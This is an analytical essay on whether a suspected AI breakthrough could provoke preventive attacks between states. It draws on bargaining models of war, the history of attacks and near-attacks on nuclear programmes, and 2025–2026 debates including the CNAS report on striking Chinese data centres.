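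The losses from nuclear retaliation could easily exceed this, and even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack. Suppose the attacker's loss is 1 from a conventional war and 100 from the destruction of several of its cities. A 3 per cent chance of retaliation would raise the expected loss from 1 to 4 and remove the incentive to attack. An 8 per cent chance would deter even an attacker certain of victory.

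This reasoning is weaker if the declining state fears something worse than losing the prize. In the example, a dominant rival can leave it with nothing but can't harm it further. Fearon's own formula doesn't set this limit, so the rival could demand anything that the declining state would accept to avoid a hopeless war. Fighting now would then be rational at any cost below 31. A cost of 100 would still prevent war, but the chance of retaliation needed to deter an attack would rise from 3 to 30 per cent. Patell and Guest think that a government could consider it worth risking nuclear war to avoid a threat to its country's survival. An attack that seemed unlikely to provoke nuclear retaliation, such as sabotage, would also have a much lower expected cost.

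### Build-ups that rivals cannot see

Fearon's model takes the shift in power as given, but states often choose to build the weapons that make them stronger. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that war can be avoided if everyone can see this choice, because a state that knows its rival would attack as soon as it started a build-up has good reason not to start. At c = 2 in the example, the declining state would rather fight than let the shift happen, so its threat to attack is believable and it may never have to carry it out.

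The threat of attack is less effective if the build-up is hidden. In the formal version of the model, Debs and Monteiro compare the cost of a build-up with its benefit and the chance of detection. If a secret programme costs 1 and would bring a benefit of 4, it is worth trying unless the rival has at least a 75 per cent chance of discovering it in time. In a response on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake stresses that new weapons also take time to affect the balance of power. This delay gives the rival an opportunity to attack.

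Neither trust nor constant suspicion is stable in these conditions. States would start secret programmes if nobody attacked without proof, because the programmes would be safe, but there would be no reason to attack if nobody had one. So some states build in secret, and states sometimes attack rivals on suspicion alone, including some that have built nothing.

The thresholds in the table show how common such mistakes could be. A government that attacked as soon as its suspicion passed 17 per cent would be wrong about five times in six, and one that waited for 44 per cent would still be wrong more than half the time. When a government expects to lose little by fighting, it needs less evidence to attack, so the war is more likely to be a mistake. Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

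AI development is harder to deter than an ordinary weapons programme, partly because algorithms are easy to hide. AI companies also expect to make money from their data centres, so a government that gave in to a threat would lose economic growth as well as a possible weapon. It might prefer to keep going and find out whether the threat is real.

### Watching and waiting

In the models described so far, any shift comes at a known time. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) study a technology that may arrive in any year. In their main case, one state already has the technology and the other is trying to get it, so the state that has it is tempted to attack to protect its monopoly. War is more likely if the expected shift is large, probable and lasting.

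Suppose that the leader would win a war 90 per cent of the time while it alone had the technology, and 50 per cent once both did. War would do each side damage worth a tenth of the prize every year, and d is again 0.9. By Bas and Coe's formula, the leader should attack if its rival has more than an 11 per cent chance of getting the technology in the coming year.

Bas and Coe see this motive in New Zealand's Musket Wars of the early nineteenth century. Maori tribes that had just bought muskets from European traders tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. The unarmed tribes would probably have got muskets too when the next ships came.

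A rival's chance of success usually rises as its work advances, so the leader has reason to watch and delay the losses of war, attacking only when the rival seems close to success. Suppose the rival is certain to succeed within 20 years and is equally likely to do so in each year. Its chance of success is 5 per cent in the first year and, if it has not yet succeeded, passes 11 per cent only in the thirteenth. By then there is a 60 per cent chance that it has already succeeded. A leader with perfect information could wait until the last moment and still attack in time.

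A rival that is making rapid progress therefore gains by hiding how far it has got, even if everyone knows that it is trying, and will want to keep inspectors out for as long as it can. A rival making slow progress may do better to let them in, because proof of slow progress can prevent an attack.

War can also begin before either side has the technology. A state that expects its rival to get it first may attack early, especially if it thinks the winner would later fight to keep its monopoly. Bas and Coe argue that uncertainty about what the technology will do makes such an early war less likely. Governments today are closer to this uncertain position, since they don't agree on whether AI could bring dominance. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) also think that war is more likely to preserve a monopoly on AGI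 than to prevent one, though they consider both unlikely.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) presents a later model in which a state sees its rival's progress toward nuclear weapons only imperfectly. The watching state still waits to attack until the rival's success seems imminent, unless the two sides make a deal. Because chance determines when the programme advances and when the watching state finds out, the same sensible policy can end in a surprise weapon, a crisis over a suspected advance, or a war against a programme that was far from success. Better monitoring may even encourage states to start such programmes, perhaps because a watching state that trusts its information is slower to attack.

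### What the models assume

All these models treat a state as one rational person. Fearon set aside wars that leaders start because they enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he considered such motives very important in practice. He also thought that analysts with the same information often disagree simply because war is complicated. Such disagreement seems likely with AI too.

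The models also leave out private companies, and a rival may not distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program made by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A rival could therefore threaten a government over a private project that the government did not control and might not fully understand.

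A more serious problem is that the theory assumes war settles the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves a commitment problem unless one side destroys the other. After an ordinary war the loser can recover and start again. An attack on data centres would probably leave the researchers and their knowledge intact.

Delaying the shift is worth much less than winning permanently. Suppose an attack preserves the balance of power and an equal division of the prize for three years, including this one, after which the shift happens anyway and the attacker gets nothing. The attack is then worthwhile only if its cost is below about 0.36, compared with 4 for a permanent victory. If the attack preserves the balance for six years, the limit is about 1.3. The attacker could strike again, as Bas and Coe note in discussing limited attacks,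 but it would bear the cost each time.

Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one particular dispute led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The models are more useful for identifying what raises the risk of war than for predicting when one will start.

Finally, the examples use exact probabilities that no government would have. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts in power from past and present military strength, and finds that standard models predict too much war because they ignore this uncertainty. That result may not fully apply to AI. Governments have no earlier breakthrough of this kind to learn from, so their estimates of Δ could be far too high or far too low.

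## What states did about rivals' nuclear programmes

Since 1941, governments have repeatedly had to decide whether to attack a rival that might be about to build nuclear weapons. Their decisions are the closest available test of the bargaining model's claim that a declining state may fight before its rival grows stronger.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States had an atomic monopoly until the Soviet test of August 1949, and some American officers and officials wanted to use it before it ended. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a December 1947 report in which the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini argued that attack was the only generally effective defence against atomic weapons, and that the United States must be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed the paragraphs containing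 this argument for President Truman's attention and told him that such a change of policy was a political decision.

Truman never made that change, but others argued for it in public even after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards and lost his post. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had worked on the bomb, held similar views. After his death in 1957 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that if others wanted to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

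Gentile thinks preventive war did not become official policy because of the American ideal of never striking first and doubt about what would justify an attack. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." His government was less committed to deterrence than the memoirs suggest, since its military planners were mainly working out how to win a war.

American leaders had good reason to doubt that they could win a war against the Soviet Union quickly. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. In 1949 an official study, the Harmon Report, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might strengthen it. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

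As the Soviet arsenal grew, so did the American temptation to attack. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars have thought, according to a review by H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic forum. *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) follows the question of preventive war up to 1955. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memo whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment, but his government formally rejected preventive war the next year.

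The Soviet Union faced a hostile power with a weapon it lacked, as a country losing an AI race would. It did not attack the United States. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, used spies to speed it up, and kept an army in Europe that could do great damage if the Americans attacked.

### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

From 1945 to 1947, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should use its monopoly on atomic bombs to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He thought the Soviet Union would probably give way, and that if it refused, a war fought while only one side had atomic bombs might be short enough to avoid utter ruin.

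Scholars still dispute whether this amounted to advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell never called for an unconditional attack, and that in public he usually expected the threat to work. But in a private letter to Walter Marseille in May 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he endorsed the threat while saying he did not think the Russians would yield without war. That November, in a talk at Westminster School in London, he said that if Soviet policy did not change, war before the Soviet Union had the bomb would be better than war afterwards or submission. Newspapers wrongly reported that he had urged immediate war.

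Russell denied several times that he had supported a preventive war, then told the BBC in 1959 that it was "entirely true" that he had. His biographer Ronald Clark accused him of falsely denying his record. Perkins thinks the denials were accurate, because Russell was denying only that he had urged an unconditional attack. He also thinks Russell's later account blurred the dates to draw attention away from the Marseille letter. The distinction between threatening war and urging an unconditional attack is fair, but Russell said in 1959 that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have their bluff called. The ultimatum he proposed would also have required Stalin to give up the weapon that would have protected the Soviet Union from further ultimatums.

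### China, 1963 and 1964

One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how far he and his officials went to find a way to prevent the test.

American officials knew little about the Chinese programme. In early 1961 US air force intelligence thought China might test a bomb later that year, while the CIA had recently predicted a test in 1963 (Burr and Richelson, 2001, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*). In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test tower in the desert at Lop Nur, but CIA analysts did not expect a test that year because they assumed that China would use plutonium and could not yet have enough of it. China had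 been making highly enriched uranium since January, and tested a uranium bomb on 16 October.

In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs listed ways to put pressure on China, including sabotage by agents from Taiwan, a blockade, air raids and a tactical nuclear weapon. They considered open force unrealistic unless the Soviet Union helped or at least approved. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces the 21 June diary entry of Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, about a White House meeting. The State Department's published version leaves out the passage about an "accidental drop".

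In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that having nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained". In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but doubted that aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could reach the sites without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack.

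In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, produced the first detailed analysis by a civilian official of what an attack on China's nuclear sites would achieve. He had already concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China while China could not reach the United States. He found that an attack might miss unknown sites and would delay China by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

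On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and he agreed. They were still willing to act with the Soviet Union, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. Burr and Richelson attribute the president's restraint to this lack of Soviet support, his fear of a wider war in Asia, the election seven weeks away and the arguments of the planner Robert Johnson. It is hard to tell which mattered most. Robert Johnson's forecast was much better than Kennedy's, since China did not become more aggressive towards its neighbours after it got the bomb.

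Kennedy called a nuclear-armed China intolerable before anyone had worked out what it would be able to do. That analysis took about a year, and it weakened the case for attacking China's nuclear programme.

### Iraq and Syria

Israel attacked Iraq's nuclear programme, which was smaller and had one vital site. It feared that Saddam Hussein would use Osirak, a research reactor that France was supplying, to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq had fought in two wars against Israel, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, spoke of preventing another Holocaust. The reactor was officially civilian and under international safeguards. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

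Supporters of the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that inspectors and French technicians would probably have noticed an attempt. After the raid, Iraq put far more effort into enriching uranium in secret. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability others have questioned, said that the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000. The political scientist Richard Betts called belief in the raid's success "the Osirak fallacy", in a study cited in Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom*.

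Israel's raid on the reactor clearly did not end Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons, and Iraq's later work was harder to find. When the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, it missed some because it did not know about them, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Inspectors uncovered much of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Iraq might have expanded the programme even without the raid, especially during its long war with Iran.

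Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification. Israel then destroyed the reactor in September 2007, before it had started operating. Syria did not retaliate, and bulldozed the ruins to hide what it had been doing. Few governments condemned the raid. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war, so the raid is the clearest success among the attacks.

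### Iran

Iran had learned from Iraq's experience to spread out its nuclear facilities and put some underground. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran, Fuhrmann listed six facilities that an attacker would probably need to destroy, and concluded that such an attack was much less likely to succeed than one against a single site.

Stuxnet, a computer worm, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by making them spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers found the worm in 2010, and journalists later traced it to the United States and Israel. It probably broke about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and soon restored production. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment and admitted more inspectors. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium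 to 60 per cent, close to the level used in weapons.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its nuclear scientists. The United States joined in on 22 June, attacking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon, but Israel's leaders argued that it was getting too close to being able to build one.

President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while in July the Pentagon put it at up to two years. The estimates depend on what Iran had left. International inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. A country can move that much uranium in a few lorries, so it may still have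 the material after bombers wreck its enrichment halls.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, less than nine months after their 2025 strikes. Their aims went well beyond Iran's nuclear programme, but they had not treated that matter as settled by the earlier strikes, whatever those had destroyed. Iran responded to both attacks with missiles and drones, and had no nuclear weapon with which to threaten the attackers.

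### Which programmes states attacked

The table compares the main cases. In some the would-be attacker had firm plans, while in others officials only discussed the idea.

| Possible attacker and target | What happened | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No attack | No |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | No attack | No, though China had a treaty with the Soviet Union |
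| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Threats, no attack | Yes, with a small arsenal |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Attack | No |
| India and Pakistan, 1982–87 | Plans, no attack | Not at first, but perhaps by 1987 |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | A deal instead | Probably not, but it could shell Seoul |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Attack | No |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Attack | No |

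Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had begun for other reasons, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of the Iranian power station at Bushehr. He describes only one attack on a state that already had nuclear weapons, and it also came during a war. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed.

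In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They found that a state was more likely to attack if it thought the other might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter states. Other researchers have since used the original data and code to reproduce one of the results, a strong link between attacks and a history of violent conflict between the two states. This confirms the calculation, but not the judgements about which plans were serious enough to count.

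The threat of retaliation may do little to stop governments from considering an attack and still stop them from carrying it out. Fear of what China and North Korea might do was part of the reason the United States didn't bomb them. India called off one raid on Pakistan at the last minute, and its officials also worried about condemnation. These cases seem to conflict with the study's finding about retaliation, but its data include serious plans as well as attacks, so they cover governments that drew up a plan and then abandoned it out of fear. The study also leaves out targets with nuclear weapons, whose retaliation would be far worse.

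The target's type of government and the layout of its nuclear programme also appear to matter. Every non-nuclear state that was attacked had an authoritarian government, although several democracies also sought nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann suggests that rivals find authoritarian governments more threatening because they are opaque and face few constraints at home. When Israel attacked Iraq and Syria in peacetime, each country had a single site whose loss would cripple its programme.

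No great power has attacked another in peacetime to stop its nuclear programme. Rivalry between great powers is the case most like an AI race between the United States and China, but the table contains only three opportunities for such an attack. If each had carried a one-in-three risk of attack, there would still have been about a 30 per cent chance of none. The documents on China are more informative than this count because they show officials weighing an attack and finding it unattractive. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) similarly finds that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war thought dominance was achievable or safe.

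### Where AI differs

The biggest difference between the nuclear cases and AI may be how much a state stands to lose if its rival succeeds. A Chinese bomb threatened to reduce American influence in Asia, while some people expect superintelligence to let one country dominate all the others. A government that believed this would have a stronger motive to attack than Kennedy had. But a country that attacked American or Chinese AI projects would be attacking a nuclear power, which no state has done in peacetime to stop a weapons programme. The United States also did not go to war to keep its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, which is a single counterexample to Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

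AI also changes much faster than nuclear programmes did. Nearly ten years passed between Mao Zedong's decision to build a bomb and China's first test, and American officials spent more than three of those years considering what to do. With leads in AI of only a few months, a president might have no time for a study like Robert Johnson's and might have to act on a first impression. A short delay would also matter more, because an AI developer set back by six months could lose its lead, whereas setting China back by six months in 1964 would have been pointless.

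An attacker could not be sure of destroying a rival's AI model, because a company can keep copies in several countries, whereas each batch of Iran's uranium can be in only one place at a time. The chips are a better target, since they are expensive, slow to replace and concentrated in large buildings. Destroying them would slow the rival's work, but the rival would still have its model and researchers, and might continue at smaller, hidden sites as Iraq did after 1981.

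Governments ran almost all nuclear weapons programmes, but private companies own the leading American AI projects. The US government can't promise a rival that these companies will slow down unless it can force them to. A rival might also hope that Washington would react less strongly to damage at a company's data centre than to an attack on a military base, particularly if nobody could prove who was responsible. Kreps and colleagues note that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations may remain covert, which weakens any threat to punish them.

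Finally, an AI data centre is useful to many more people than a reactor in the Syrian desert. The same chips may serve banks, hospitals and foreign customers, including some in the attacker's own country or its allies, so an attack would do wide damage and be hard to justify. The owner is also less willing to give up such a useful project under threat. But civilian use has been poor protection in the past. Osirak and Bushehr were both officially civilian, and Iran struck commercial data centres in the Gulf in the war of 2026.

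## Whether a suspected AI breakthrough would bring an attack

Analysts disagree widely about whether a suspected AI breakthrough would lead a rival to attack. According to Patell and Guest, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are the writers who consider preventive conflict most likely. Those three expect rivals to sabotage any project that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. At the other extreme, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND think the probability of war is low. Most writers in between accept that an attack could be rational for a government that was sure enough of what AI could do, but they disagree about whether any government would be that sure.

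### How the case for racing gives rivals a reason to attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing to superintelligence should also expect rivals to consider attacking. They assume the premises of that case only for the sake of argument.

The case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Military power would have to jump suddenly, because rivals with their own projects could keep pace with gradual improvement. The new AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The case also assumes that states are rational, put their survival first and understand what superintelligence could do, since a government that didn't understand this would have no reason to race.

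If all this is true, the leaders of China and Russia know that an American project threatens their countries' survival, and that they must act before it succeeds because resistance would be useless afterwards. Katzke and Futerman call an attack made for this reason preemptive, though it would be preventive by the usual distinction.

Some Americans have given rivals reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so that prospect would probably worry Russian leaders.

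Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions in which a country could race without much risk of war: its rivals don't see the importance of superintelligence, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals think they can win. They set these aside because their argument assumes that rivals do see the importance of superintelligence, a project of this size would be very hard to hide, and the leader might lose a race that its rivals think they can win.

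But all three exceptions partly apply in 2026. Many influential people in China doubt that superintelligence is near, algorithms are easy to hide, and Chinese developers are close enough behind that the Chinese government may well expect to catch up. Katzke and Futerman have shown that advocates of racing can't consistently ignore the danger of attack. This is a good objection to racing, but it doesn't establish what China would do.

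### From fear to attack

A government that fears a rival's AI project must still decide whether attacking would leave it better off. Katzke and Futerman accept that full nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the attacker as letting the United States finish its project. They therefore expect a government that thinks it can keep the war small to launch a limited attack, using cyberweapons, conventional weapons or perhaps tactical nuclear weapons.

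A simple calculation shows how sure the attacker would have to be. Suppose it considers nuclear war and domination by its rival equally bad, and wants the lowest possible chance of suffering either. If it does nothing, its rival will dominate it with probability q. An attack has a probability s of removing that danger but a probability e of starting a nuclear war. The chance of disaster is then:

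- Without an attack: q
- With an attack: e + (1 − e)q(1 − s)

Attacking is better only if e is less than qs/(1 − q(1 − s)). The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war that the attacker should accept.

| Chance of domination if it does nothing | If the attack has a 20% chance of working | If the attack has a 50% chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 12.5% | 3% | 7% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% |
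| 90% | 64% | 82% |

A government that thought each of Patell and Guest's three doubts had a 50 per cent chance of being right would put the chance of domination at 12.5 per cent. Even if an attack had a 50 per cent chance of working, the government would have to be at least 93 per cent sure of avoiding nuclear war. A government that was 90 per cent sure of being dominated should attack even if nuclear war was the more likely result. Fear of domination would therefore give leaders reason to attack if they were nearly certain of Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, but mostly would not if they had ordinary doubts. This fits Karl Mueller's argument that fear of a breakthrough could motivate an attack whether or not the breakthrough was possible.

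The figures fall quickly if the government considers nuclear war worse than domination or thinks it might catch up without attacking. The table's 33 per cent limit drops to 14 per cent if the government either considers nuclear war twice as bad as domination or gives itself an even chance of catching up before its rival can use the lead. If both are true, the limit is 7 per cent.

It is less clear what would count as a successful attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that the attacker only has to destroy enough data centres and chip factories to remove the American lead, which is easier than ending the project for good. But the United States would probably hit Chinese data centres in return. China has far fewer advanced chips and more trouble buying replacements, so such an exchange could leave it further behind.

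Data centres are vulnerable to attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. The strikes interrupted the power supply and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work. Iran was already at war, though, and was not trying to stop an AI breakthrough, so its attack is better evidence that drones can disable a data centre than that a government would start a war to do so.

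China could also follow closely behind American companies, which would cost less than a war. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and might never. A government that mainly wants useful AI in its factories and armed forces can let American companies pay for the discoveries and copy what works. Following would be less attractive if American companies stopped selling their best models, or if AI research sped up so much that being a few months behind left China helpless.

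### Why disbelief lowers the risk of war

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that scepticism about superintelligence makes a preventive war less likely. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and leaders who have never dealt with anything like it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall and his co-authors also consider this complacency dangerous, because it leads governments to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

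They also argue that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and that bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. They find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

But disbelief may not last. Dean Ball thought most officials in the Trump administration were sceptical in 2025, but they now have METR's measurements and the public statements of AI executives to consider. In September 2026, as Rendall and colleagues note, the president proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A politician might say this about any industry, so it doesn't prove that Trump expects AI to bring dominance. But if a government's estimate of the chance of domination rose from 5 to 50 per cent, the risk of nuclear war it should accept for an attack with even odds of success would rise from 3 to 33 per cent.

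Rendall and colleagues accept that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

The Cuban crisis also gives a reason to expect that a government would not attack immediately. President Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the missile sites, but he chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down. Kennedy also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A government frightened by a rival's AI might likewise begin with an ultimatum. Ending the crisis would be harder, because nobody could easily confirm that a company had stopped improving its AI, whereas aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving Cuba.

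War could also begin without anyone believing in superintelligence. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. Rivals could also misjudge their relative strength, because AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already broken into its military systems.

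James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, sees a possible benefit in the same weakness. Commanders who suspect that hackers have penetrated their systems can't be confident that any complicated operation will work. If both sides are equally exposed, both may be more reluctant to start a war. This restraint depends on commanders worrying about intrusions they haven't found, and the danger that Rendall and colleagues describe arises when that worry is absent.

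Fearon also thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, even if AI makes one look more promising. He worries more about an intense crisis or the early stages of a war, when each side might fear that the other would strike first. A dispute over Taiwan that AI made harder to control may therefore be more likely to lead to disaster than a sudden raid on a data centre.

Uncertainty about what AGI will do could make leaders more or less likely to attack, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a paper on preventive attacks against rival AI programmes. Leaders might feel especially strong pressure to act because they can imagine the worst, but they might also be reluctant to take great risks while they don't know how large or near the danger is.

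### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash set aside the technical question of whether AGI will arrive and ask how it would affect relations between states if it did. Their framework has four variables:

1. The expected shift in the balance of power, including its size, its speed and how long it would last.
2. How well different kinds of preventive action would work.
3. How much each kind would cost.
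4. Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. This includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without going to war.

The second variable helps explain why even an enormous shift in power might not lead to war, since an attack that can't succeed is pointless however frightened the attacker is. The fourth explains why Britain does not consider bombing American data centres, even though an American lead in AI would leave Britain far behind too.

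According to findings quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), leaders would be most likely to attack if they believed AGI would bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expected the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. If AI instead spread slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that was behind would have time to catch up. Leaders facing enemies committed to their destruction might risk an attack if they thought it could save them without starting a general war.

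Few situations would meet all these conditions. Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

Their variables may also explain why they think a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. A country that already had AGI would know what it could do, while a country attacking to stop a rival from getting it would have to guess. The country with AGI might also use it to find targets, disable defences and limit retaliation, so its attack would be more likely to work and it would lose less in the war. A country that was behind would have weaker weapons than the rival it was attacking.

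A leader would also have reasons not to attack. If its AI was improving rapidly, it might be able to stay ahead without fighting, and it could try to slow its rival by cutting off the rival's chip supply. Most importantly, its monopoly on AGI would protect it from nuclear retaliation only if AGI could do what Fearon thinks it can't.

The leader's incentive to attack depends heavily on how long its monopoly would last. In the example based on Bas and Coe's formula, a leader should attack if its rival has more than an 11 per cent chance of getting the technology within a year. A rival four to seven months behind would almost certainly exceed that threshold on the day the leader succeeded. Under the formula, the leader should then attack immediately, but only because the example assumed that it would lose little in a war compared with what it stood to gain. If both sides were nuclear powers,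 a short monopoly could leave the leader with a strong motive to attack, no safe way to do it and very little time to decide.

If Burdette and Demelash are right, the country in the lead, currently the United States, is the most likely to attack. Katzke and Futerman focus instead on the danger that China or Russia would attack an American project. Chinese planners who read both arguments might conclude that China is in danger whether it waits or catches up.

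The finding changed slightly between versions. The working paper compared the likelihood of preventive "war" in the two situations. The later *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* refers to preventive "attacks" and "military action", though it still concludes that the probability of war is low. The new wording suits AI better, because a state might bomb a single site or sabotage a power supply without starting a war. For the same reason, a low probability of war does not imply an equally low probability of attack.

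### The CNAS report and strikes on Chinese data centres

In late summer 2026 a think-tank report brought the idea of bombing Chinese data centres into the news. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official and the deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific security programme, wrote the report, *Superpowers and AGI*, which was published on 27 August. Its executive summary makes nine recommendations and doesn't mention military strikes. The closest recommendation is to hold an exercise to work out under what circumstances and how the US might try to halt a Chinese AGI project. Others include preparing to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI if China develops it first, and opening diplomatic channels with China about AI.

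Stokes went further than this summary suggests. According to press accounts, he wrote that the United States should, in some circumstances, consider attacking the data centres used to train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before the system existed. Government agencies would have to choose targets and weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

Stokes discussed the idea again at an online event a week after publication, according to a *South China Morning Post* account quoted in *Look who wants to start another war!*, a blog post by ludditus. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, which included espionage as well as strikes.

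The proposal became more definite as others retold it. The *Post*'s headline was "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first". By 4 September, an OECD database of AI incidents had an entry titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). The OECD title loses the difference between urging a government to prepare for a decision and proposing that it attack.

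According to the AI-written summary beneath the OECD title, critics widely called the recommendation reckless. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the non-profit Project on Government Oversight, warned about the dangers of such strikes. Stokes was also aware of these dangers. Hotznplotzn, an online commenter who looked for the source of the press quotations, repeats one in which Stokes said bombing would "cross a major threshold" in relations between the two countries.

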